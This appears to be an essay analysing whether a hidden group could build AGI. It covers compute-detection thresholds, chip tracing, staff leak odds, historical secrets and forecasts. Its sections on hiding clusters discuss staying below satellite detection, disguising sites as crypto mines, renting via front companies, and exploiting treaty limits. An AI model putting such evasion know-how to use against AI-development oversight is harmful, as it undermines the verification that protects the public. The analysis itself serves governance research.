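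The US government's legal power to take over a laboratory is also uncertain. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, but it is unclear whether courts would let a president use it to demand a model's weights. Congress could authorise this by law, but probably not within a few weeks.

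It would be less confrontational for the government to buy shares. In June 2026 Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A small stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some information, but not the right to decide what a company does with AGI.

Some of the companies now want the government to have more power over them. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested letting the government block training runs and releases, and requiring laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after his first call for oversight. It also quotes the White House adviser David Sacks,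 who called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the costs more easily than startups.

A clandestine group would presumably ignore such rules, but 90 days would be far too short for it to catch up. With 1,000 H100s, it would need at least a year just to match Grok 4 from scratch. Stopping the laboratories would give a small group a realistic chance only if the stop lasted for years and the government failed to find the group, or if AGI was already a single step away and that step needed little compute.

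## Could an AGI project stay hidden?

How easily someone could build AGI in secret depends mostly on how much computing power AGI needs, and partly on how many people have to know about it. A group training a model on 1,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment would look normal on a hotel. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 150,000 chips, which use as much electricity as a city.

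### Electricity, cooling and buildings

An H100, including its share of the server around it, draws 1 kilowatt according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and 1.3 kilowatts according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The table shows how much power clusters of different sizes would draw and what they would look like from outside, assuming 40% utilisation as before.

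| H100s | Power | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1–0.13 MW | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | A commercial building with chillers like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ | A fairly small building with cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
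| 150,000 | 150–195 MW | $5.2 \times 10^{26}$ | A large AI data centre |

Cooling equipment is the main giveaway, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. The 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers next to such a small building would look odd. The 1,000-chip cluster can use air-cooled chillers, which supermarkets and offices also have. The 100 chips need only a packaged unit of the kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

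Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. That is a single test with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

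The 150,000-chip cluster would stand out. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a real site of about this size, with computing capacity equal to about 151,000 H100s, 133 megawatts of computing equipment and a cost of $5 billion. Epoch could tell from a satellite image that two of the buildings were running, because the cooling fans were blurred and cars were parked at the entrances. Construction attracts attention too. OpenAI's much larger site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

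Electricity records provide only limited evidence of a hidden AI project. A cluster in training draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A group could disguise a 10-megawatt AI project as one of these mines, while a 100-kilowatt project would look like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

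A small group could not afford enough chips for satellites to detect it easily. With $50 million, it could buy about 1,900 H100s at the 2025 price, or rent about 7,000 for 100 days at November 2026 prices. Satellite detection becomes reliable at 10,000.

A rich state could try to hide something much bigger. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats secret power generation as possible. A state might also put the chips underground or under the sea. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater data centres are to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

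Public searches also miss a lot. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing from it. A site's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Any given capability also becomes easier to hide over time. Chips do about 1.6 times as much per watt each year, so the power needed to repeat Grok 4's run would fall from 150 megawatts to 10 in

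$$\frac{\ln 15}{\ln 1.6} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

If better methods also cut the compute needed threefold each year, it would take only about 1.7 years to match Grok 4's performance with 10 megawatts of power. Such improvements mostly help hidden projects catch up with others rather than get there first.

### Chips, money and people

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this data, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and nearly seven times the number of chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A cluster of a thousand chips would be about 0.1% of those million untraced chips.

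Smugglers can supply that many chips. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites journalists who interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At the 2025 price, $100 million would buy nearly 4,000 chips, though the smugglers' mark-up would reduce that number.

A small group may find it easier to hide if it rents chips than if it buys them. Rented chips sit in a known data centre among thousands of others, so the group has no building or electricity bill of its own. The cloud company knows who pays, but it doesn't normally inspect what a customer is training, so a front company could hide the project's purpose for as long as it paid its bills. That may be enough secrecy for a small group, even though the company itself would be visible.

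Staff are a risk that grows quickly with numbers. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance each year of revealing the project, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ people keep the secret for $t$ years is

$$0.99^{\,n \times t}$$

If each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking each year, a group of ten would have a 74% chance of keeping the project secret for three years. For 100 people the chance would be 5%, and for 1,000 it would be practically zero. The 1% is only an illustration, and careful selection and monitoring can lower it. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

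Recruiting famous researchers leaves another trace, since their colleagues notice when they stop publishing and won't say where they work. A group of unknown people avoids this but lacks the researchers most likely to succeed.

### What the Manhattan Project managed to hide

The Manhattan Project kept a secret among far more people than the formula would suggest. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and, with turnover, half a million or more over its lifetime. It cost about $2 billion and built towns in Tennessee, New Mexico and Washington State.

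The Manhattan Project leaked constantly. Army investigators dealt with more than 1,500 cases of people passing classified information to unauthorized people. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a forbidden city in New Mexico and named Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. But leaks reveal a project only if the right person hears and believes them. Few of these reached anybody who could put them together, because most workers didn't know what they were making and newspapers had agreed to a censorship request.

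Harry Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was for only after he became president in April 1945. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, says that the project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A few congressional leaders did learn about it in 1944. The Soviet government had spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Germany had no such spies, and captured German physicists were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945.

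In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A similar halt in publication would be a weaker clue to a secret AGI project today, because withholding AI research has become normal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, but that the leading laboratories no longer do this for their best models.

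A government at war could therefore hide an enormous project from its own public for about three years, but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. That government could censor the press and rely on patriotic workers, and commercial satellites did not yet exist. A modern AGI project would lack these advantages.

### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, kept a much smaller secret for much longer. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish a key that anyone could use to lock a message, and only the receiver could unlock the message.

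Ellis didn't know how to make such a key. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way in 1973, reportedly in about half an hour. His method uses two large prime numbers, which a computer can easily multiply but has great difficulty recovering from the product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another way for two people to agree on a key.

Outsiders soon made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years on the idea and two to four years on the methods. It didn't reveal its work until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

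This is the better precedent for a small group with a clever method. The work needed only a few people and hardly any equipment, so satellites and chip records would not have revealed it. But the secret gave GCHQ little advantage, partly because computers of the time were too slow to make the methods convenient. The outsiders got the credit and had far more influence on the world.

The comparison is imperfect because Cocks and Ellis, unlike a band of hackers, were vetted civil servants whom the law required to keep quiet. AGI is also much more valuable and far more people are looking for it, so outsiders might find the same method sooner. The case is known only because GCHQ eventually disclosed it. Nobody can count the inventions that are still secret, so successful secrecy is probably more common than the known examples suggest.

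### What an international halt would have to catch

Researchers who want to stop the race to superintelligence have thought hardest about hidden projects, because a halt could do more harm than good if somebody carried on in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out a detailed proposal for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research.

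Countries would have to move any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. An owner could legally keep 16 or fewer H100s at home. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each training limit at 40% utilisation.

| Activity | Proposed rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| Training from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
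| Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |

The post-training limit comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft counts any training of a model that existed when the treaty began as post-training, so a group couldn't download a strong model and keep training it indefinitely. It also gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate their larger clusters.

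The small group with 1,000 H100s would break the $10^{24}$ limit after 29 days. It would already have broken the law by plugging in a seventeenth chip, but the law could be enforced only if someone noticed.

MIRI's team argues that governments could catch countries that sign the agreement and then cheat, because cheating requires both chips and researchers, and governments can watch both. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. Supplier records, power data, spies and whistleblowers would help them find existing chips. Auditors would work inside companies that used to do frontier research. A country that got caught would face sanctions and, in the extreme case, attacks on its data centres.

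This answer works better for new chips than for existing ones. One of the team's researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. Someone with 500,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month, although the agreement's supporters expect the number of these chips to fall as some wear out and inspectors find others.

Nuclear inspections give a mixed precedent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early international safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But others discovered those weapons programmes, or the countries abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. An AI project may leave less time for either, since a few hundred days of training could be enough to build AGI.

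Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project makes a similar proposal in *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the team's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that anyone cheating with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, because the legal projects would keep adding chips while the hidden one couldn't.

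*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects. A commenter there quotes its estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal started, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 1,500 times the small group's computing power, so the "more than a decade" figure applies to a state. A small group would need even longer, unless it had a much better method.

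How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political question. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, compares AI verification to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The two sides argued over the number of inspections, but neither side's number came from a technical calculation. The treaty left out underground tests because they were the hardest to check.

### Where the proposed limits fail

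Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms would undermine their limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP could match today's $10^{24}$ in

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

Anyone could then use 16 chips to do in under three weeks what the agreement was meant to forbid. Progress can also come in jumps, which might arrive with little warning. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

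This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, even though they dislike the idea. Restrictions on research would be difficult to enforce. They acknowledge early evidence that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people rather than chips, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A good list of those people would still miss an unknown student with an unusual idea.

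They also admit that the agreement would fail if an alternative to deep learning succeeded, since the alternative would probably need far less computing power. Byrnes's brain-like AI is that kind of alternative. A run at his upper limit of about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would take 36 days on 16 H100s, a cluster that nobody has to declare. The run would be illegal without approval, but none of the proposed detection methods would be likely to find it.

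Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI and reached a similar conclusion. As the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, finding hidden clusters becomes impractical sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known data centres. Decentralised training would make hidden clusters even harder to find by spreading one project over many small sites.

Critics have asked how a halt would stop a drug cartel, which has plenty of money, experience of smuggling and no interest in treaties. A MIRI researcher called this a non-trivial problem and answered that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and few experts would want to join the cartel. That seems right if an AGI needs 100,000 chips, but if it needs ten, the cartel's money would hardly matter and the obstacle would be finding someone who knew the method.

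### A secret model in a famous company

A frontier laboratory can hide a model, though not its own existence, its aim of building AGI or roughly how many chips it has. Its data centres look the same from space whether they serve customers or train a new model.

Kokotajlo thinks a laboratory that built AGI would keep it secret for at least some months by default. He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to want to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and the government shutting them down. AI systems would be doing much of the research by then, so fewer employees would need to know about it.

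Kokotajlo regards this as dangerous because a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was safe, and those same people would control it if it was safe. He used to think openness would make the race worse. He now believes that companies are racing as hard as they can anyway, and that China would find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public did. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models the companies use internally.

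The release delays that Cloutier and colleagues reported, up to 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos and 218 for OpenAI's GPT-4, fit his guess of three to nine months. But a company can withhold a model without hiding it. Anthropic has publicly discussed the Mythos models, even though the general public can't use them. Companies want credit for their progress, and telling investors about a powerful model helps them raise money for the next one.

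Kokotajlo says he would be wrong if AGI could learn only from millions of interactions with customers, because a company would then have to show it to customers while it learned. Employees could also talk, although outsiders might dismiss a leaker's claims as more hype. Foreign governments may also discover a project without a leaker. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found today's leading data centres vulnerable to attackers who could steal or spy on models.

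So the public could be wrong about whether AGI exists while being right about who would have it.

### Which projects could stay secret

A state has the best chance of hiding a large project because it can censor, vet staff, build on military land and supply its own power. Even so, the Manhattan Project suggests that a state should expect its main rivals to find out. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but governments may build them once they take superintelligence seriously.

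A small team with billions of dollars has few people who could leak, but if it needs 150,000 chips, it has to buy or rent them from companies that will notice such a large customer. Its best option is to lie about what the chips are for, but not every lie would be believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a big AI company claiming to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would look suspicious.

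Criminals can obtain chips without a paper trail, but the police may already be watching them for other reasons. Criminals could hide an AI project more easily if they kept it well away from the rest of their business.

A self-funded group of ten people has little trouble staying hidden. Its cluster looks like a hotel's plant room or somebody else's data centre, and it has no investors to impress. But the same things that make it hard to find also make it weak, unless AGI needs very little computing power. In that case the group could succeed without anyone noticing, but so could other groups, and judging by the history of public-key cryptography, one of them might do so within a few years.

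Staying hidden would also become harder once the group had built AGI. To do much with it, the group would have to run many copies, which requires chips, or sell their work, which requires finding customers. The group could pass the work off as that of a very productive human company for a while, but it would keep the secret longest by barely using the AGI.

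## How well can anyone predict which kind of group will get there first?

Forecasters put the chance that a company will build AGI first at nearly 90%. No public forecast gives a separate figure for a small clandestine group, and it is hard to derive one from the history of invention, because small groups look like the usual winners or like rare exceptions depending on which inventions you pick and which step of each invention you count.

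### What forecasters say

On Metaculus, people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. By late October 2026, about 1,900 of them had forecast when the first general AI would arrive, but only 98 had answered a question about who would develop it. At that time, the Metaculus forecasts were 87% for a for-profit corporation (129 forecasters) and 11% for a government project (97 forecasters). The for-profit figure had changed very little since December 2024, when it was 90% (118 forecasts).

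Metaculus's 2025 forecast for who would develop the first transformative AI was less one-sided: 76% for a for-profit developer, 15% for a government, 5% for a non-profit, 5% for the open-source community, 4% for a university and 1% for anyone else. These add up to 106%, so the difference between 1% and 5% means little.

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) names companies. In 2025, its 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, there were 78 forecasters, and Anthropic had risen to 26.4%, while Alphabet and OpenAI had hardly moved. "Other" had 10.5%.

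Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a similar question called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* In November 2025, its 60 traders gave companies a combined 91% chance, governments 9%, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers a combined 0.7%. On another Manifold question, 88 traders in April 2026 gave a 67% chance that AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to its models. The other 33% covers all other kinds of company, governments and hackers.

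In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that someone would launch an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo in February 2028, more than two years before the median date for the first general AI. Yet forecasters gave a government project only an 11% chance of building that AI. They may expect such a project to pay companies to do the work, or to start too late. Different people may also have made the two forecasts, since only 91 answered the question about the launch.

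### Where a hidden group would fit

A secret team could fall under almost any of these options. If it had registered a business, it would probably count as a for-profit corporation. Anonymous programmers who published their code might count as the open-source community, and those who didn't would count as "other". The 10.5% for "other" must also cover every developer that the question doesn't name, probably including most neolabs and Chinese companies. So 10.5% is only a loose upper limit on the chance that a small hidden group gets there first, and it isn't an upper limit at all if forecasters would count the group under another option.

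A hidden group might also build AGI first without anyone else knowing. Manifold's question resolves to whoever first reveals AGI in public, so traders have no reason to bet on a group that would keep quiet. If a forecasting site had asked in 1970 who would invent public-key cryptography, it would have awarded the points in 1976 to people who picked a university, because GCHQ's earlier invention stayed secret until 1997.

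Bets by insiders could make forecasts about the known laboratories more accurate. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information. When these employees bet, they move the price towards what they know. But members of a secret group would have a strong reason not to bet on themselves.

Forecasters also have little incentive to get small probabilities right. Metaculus may not settle its 2021 question about a government project until the end of 2099, though it would do so earlier if AGI arrived. Even a forecaster who lives to see the result would gain very little from working out whether a small group's chance is 0.5% or 2%. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If someone believes the chance is $p$ but reports $q$, the expected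 loss is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Reporting 2% when one believes 0.5% lowers a forecaster's expected logarithmic score by about 0.008. Reporting 80% when one believes 50% lowers it by about 0.22, or 27 times as much. A sensible forecaster would therefore spend the time on the second question, although a fourfold error about small groups could matter a great deal to someone planning for them.

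The prediction also depends on how AGI is defined. *Forecasting AGI* notes that robotic skills are probably the hardest requirement in one popular question about AGI's arrival, so a system could do all purely intellectual work and still not qualify. That requirement would put a small group without robots at a disadvantage, even if it built such a system.

### Earlier predictions about who would lead

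Forecasts about who will lead in AI have a mixed record. In the early 1980s, many Americans expected Japan's government to win. It had started a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason with logic, and in a 1983 book the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate the industry. DARPA started its own AI initiative partly in response. Japan spent more than $400 million and ended the project in 1992 without taking the lead, largely because the method didn't work well enough. In 2011, Yudkowsky expected a small team to build AGI. His forecast also depended on a view about methods, and the field soon moved in a different direction with deep learning.

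In December 2018 Elon Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that he gave the company a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later and released ChatGPT in 2022. Musk was right that money would matter, but he underestimated OpenAI's ability to raise it.

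In a memo leaked in 2023, the Google engineer Luke Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open-source developers were overtaking both. A month later, at an event in India, an investor asked Sam Altman whether three excellent engineers with $10 million could build something like OpenAI's models. Altman answered that competing with OpenAI on training such models was "totally hopeless", but that people should try anyway. He had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, but his prediction has been more accurate than Sernau's so far. Open-weight models have stayed within a year of the best closed ones, but nearly all the leading open-weight models come from companies with far more than $10 million.

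Forecasting sites did well on two questions from the same year. For *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 136 forecasters gave an 83% chance, and the answer was yes within a year. For *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023), 43 forecasters gave 85%. Metaculus settled it as yes on 6 September 2023, the day Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B came out, presumably because of that model. If so, the standard for a frontier lab was low, since Falcon used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The questions also overlap, because a frontier laboratory in China would have made both answers yes.

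In April 2025, 43 traders on the Manifold market *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. Those three companies had the leading models that December, although which model was best depended on the test.

On Good Judgment Open's question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, the crowd gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization" 28%, and the correct answer was "another organization". This is mildly encouraging for small groups, since the contest uses the same sort of puzzle that Johan Land and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau did well on. But the winning category included every large company that the question hadn't named, and the crowd had thought it almost as likely as OpenAI.

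People have predicted the next year or two reasonably well by assuming that the current leaders would stay near the top. The worst predictions were made ten or more years ahead and relied on the wrong method.

### Five inventions

Supporters and critics of the small-group idea often argue from past inventions. In 1903 the favourite to build the first aeroplane was Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the War Department and about $20,000 from the Smithsonian. His machine fell into the Potomac River twice. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in North Carolina. They had spent less than $1,000, which came from their bicycle business.

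The Wrights had tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and worked out how to control an aircraft in a turn. At this stage they learned from other people's published experiments and exchanged hundreds of letters with the engineer Octave Chanute. They became secretive later, and made no flights between October 1905 and May 1908 while they looked for buyers. Several European inventors got into the air during that time.

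Hardly anyone expected nuclear power in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea in a speech as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London without a permanent job, read a report of the speech and thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938. The first artificial chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942, as part of the Manhattan Project. The US government spent about $2 billion on the project to turn Szilard's idea, which had cost him almost nothing, into a bomb.

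Bitcoin is the closest precedent for a secretive inventor. Banks and companies had tried to create digital money for years, and the best-known company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a design in October 2008 and started the network on ordinary computers in January 2009. Nobody has proved who Nakamoto was, but the project itself was public. Nakamoto released the design and the code because the system needed strangers to join it, whereas an AGI would work without them.

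Three university researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming chips, and it won a competition that teams including the companies NEC and Xerox had won in the two previous years. The transformer came from Google in 2017. Its eight authors trained the larger version in their paper in three and a half days on eight chips, which almost any small company could have afforded. Google also paid their salaries and gave them colleagues and spare computers for earlier experiments. However, OpenAI made the most of the invention.

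| Invention | Few people | Little money | Outside a large organisation | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chain reaction, the idea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chain reaction, the bomb | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bitcoin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the inventor's name |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transformer | Yes | Only the final training | No | No |

If a "small group" just means few people, and being first means having the idea first, small groups were first in all five cases. Only the Wrights and Nakamoto still qualify if the group must also have had little money, had no large organisation behind it, and produced something that worked. None of the five was a small group that hid its project until it succeeded.

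### How the choice of cases decides the answer

One could just as easily choose five cases that favour large organisations: the transistor (Bell Labs), the Moon landing (NASA), the sequencing of the human genome (mostly public laboratories), AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures (DeepMind) and GPT-3 (OpenAI). This list is at least as relevant to AGI as the other, and two of its cases are AI systems. The base rate for US government control of inventions also depends on which cases are chosen.

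People also remember some inventors better than others. Two brothers who beat a government-funded scientist make a good story, and an industrial team that made the expected improvement on schedule doesn't. Suppose that small groups make a share $s$ of all breakthroughs, and that a small group's breakthrough is $k$ times as likely as a large organisation's to end up on a list of examples. Small groups' share of the list will then be

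$$\frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}$$

If small groups make 10% of breakthroughs, and their breakthroughs are five times as likely to be remembered as others, they will fill 36% of a list of remembered breakthroughs. Nobody knows the real difference in memorability, so this calculation can't be used to correct a real list, but it shows how easily a modest share can look like a pattern.

Failed inventors are even easier to forget. Percy Pilcher, a British engineer, had built a powered aircraft but died in a glider crash in 1899 before he could test it, and few people know his name. Counting such failures would greatly lower the estimated chance that one particular group succeeds. Counting them matters less to whether some small group will be first, because many groups with poor chances can still produce one winner.

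### Sudden jumps in technology

AGI would be easier for a small group to build if it came from one sudden advance, so it matters how often such advances happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for them systematically and collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

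The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology had been improving by $r$ units a year and moved from $x_1$ in year $t_1$ to $x_2$ in year $t_2$, the size of the jump is

$$\frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

For instance, if something gained two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

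*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that caused large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%. The events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

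The 32% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as its author suggests assuming, the share falls to 8%. Trends can also run for centuries, and Grace calculates that a given trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year.

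Most of the jumps came after 1800, and four of the ten involved speed across the Atlantic. They often occurred when a technology passed a threshold. By 1919 aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles across the ocean without stopping. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone following aeroplanes rather than ships could have seen this coming. Byrnes's brain-like AI might similarly improve for years while it was still worse than a language model, then suddenly pass it.

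Jumps were much more common in single features than in overall performance. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had 32 large jumps, counting the less certain ones. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had none. AGI requires good performance across nearly all intellectual work, which seems closer to the second kind, though six trends are very few. Neither of the AI trends showed a big jump. The winning error rate in AlexNet's competition had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, from about 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then cut it by 10.5 points, a little over four years of progress at the previous year's rate. AlexNet changed the whole field, but AI Impacts requires at least ten years of progress at once for even a moderate jump.

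A sudden jump also needn't come from a small group. AI Impacts didn't classify its ten events by who was responsible, but most clearly required a state or a large company. Only two people, Alcock and Brown, made the 1919 flight, but they flew a modified Vickers bomber. The best example of a small team with modest means is the superconductor, which university physicists in Alabama and Houston discovered in 1987. Pyramids and bridges are expensive, though, so a study of methods or algorithms might have found more small teams.

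*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives reasons why large jumps in progress should be rare in fields where many people are already trying hard to improve. If all parts of a problem are necessary, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If researchers can instead make progress on any of several parts, good and bad luck tend to cancel out across their contributions. For $n$ independent contributions of similar size, the relative variation in total progress is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is one-tenth as large with 100 contributions as with one. Byrnes would presumably reply that a new learning method would replace most of the existing contributions rather than add to them. The argument works for improvements to language models but applies much less to a substitute for them.

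Smaller jumps are common and still hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million records of electronic components. They counted an advance whenever a capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, improved by more than about 26% between observations near the top of the market. In the 29 capabilities they examined most closely, 78% of these bursts lasted only one year. When they tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, adding 20 market indicators, including competition between manufacturers, did not improve on forecasts based only on each capability's own history. They were predicting when an advance would happen rather than who would make it, though information about competition might have been expected to help with timing.

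### A rough first version

Small groups can sometimes get there first by attempting a simpler design. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, also from AI Impacts, argues that the first version of an invention is almost always terrible, because its builders ignore everything except making it work. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 at the Hughes company with about $50,000. His competitors were pursuing designs that were more useful but harder to build. One of them, TRG, had about $1 million from the Pentagon, which classified the project. Gordon Gould, who had brought the idea to TRG, couldn't get a security clearance to work on it.

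The atomic bomb was an exception, since the first ones were already devastating. The same essay attributes this to the scarcity of uranium and plutonium and the hurry to build a usable weapon, which left little room for crude prototypes. If AGI develops as the laser did, a small group might build a slow, unreliable version that barely qualifies, while the laboratories work on something they can sell. The group would be first, but the laboratories might have the first useful version soon afterwards.

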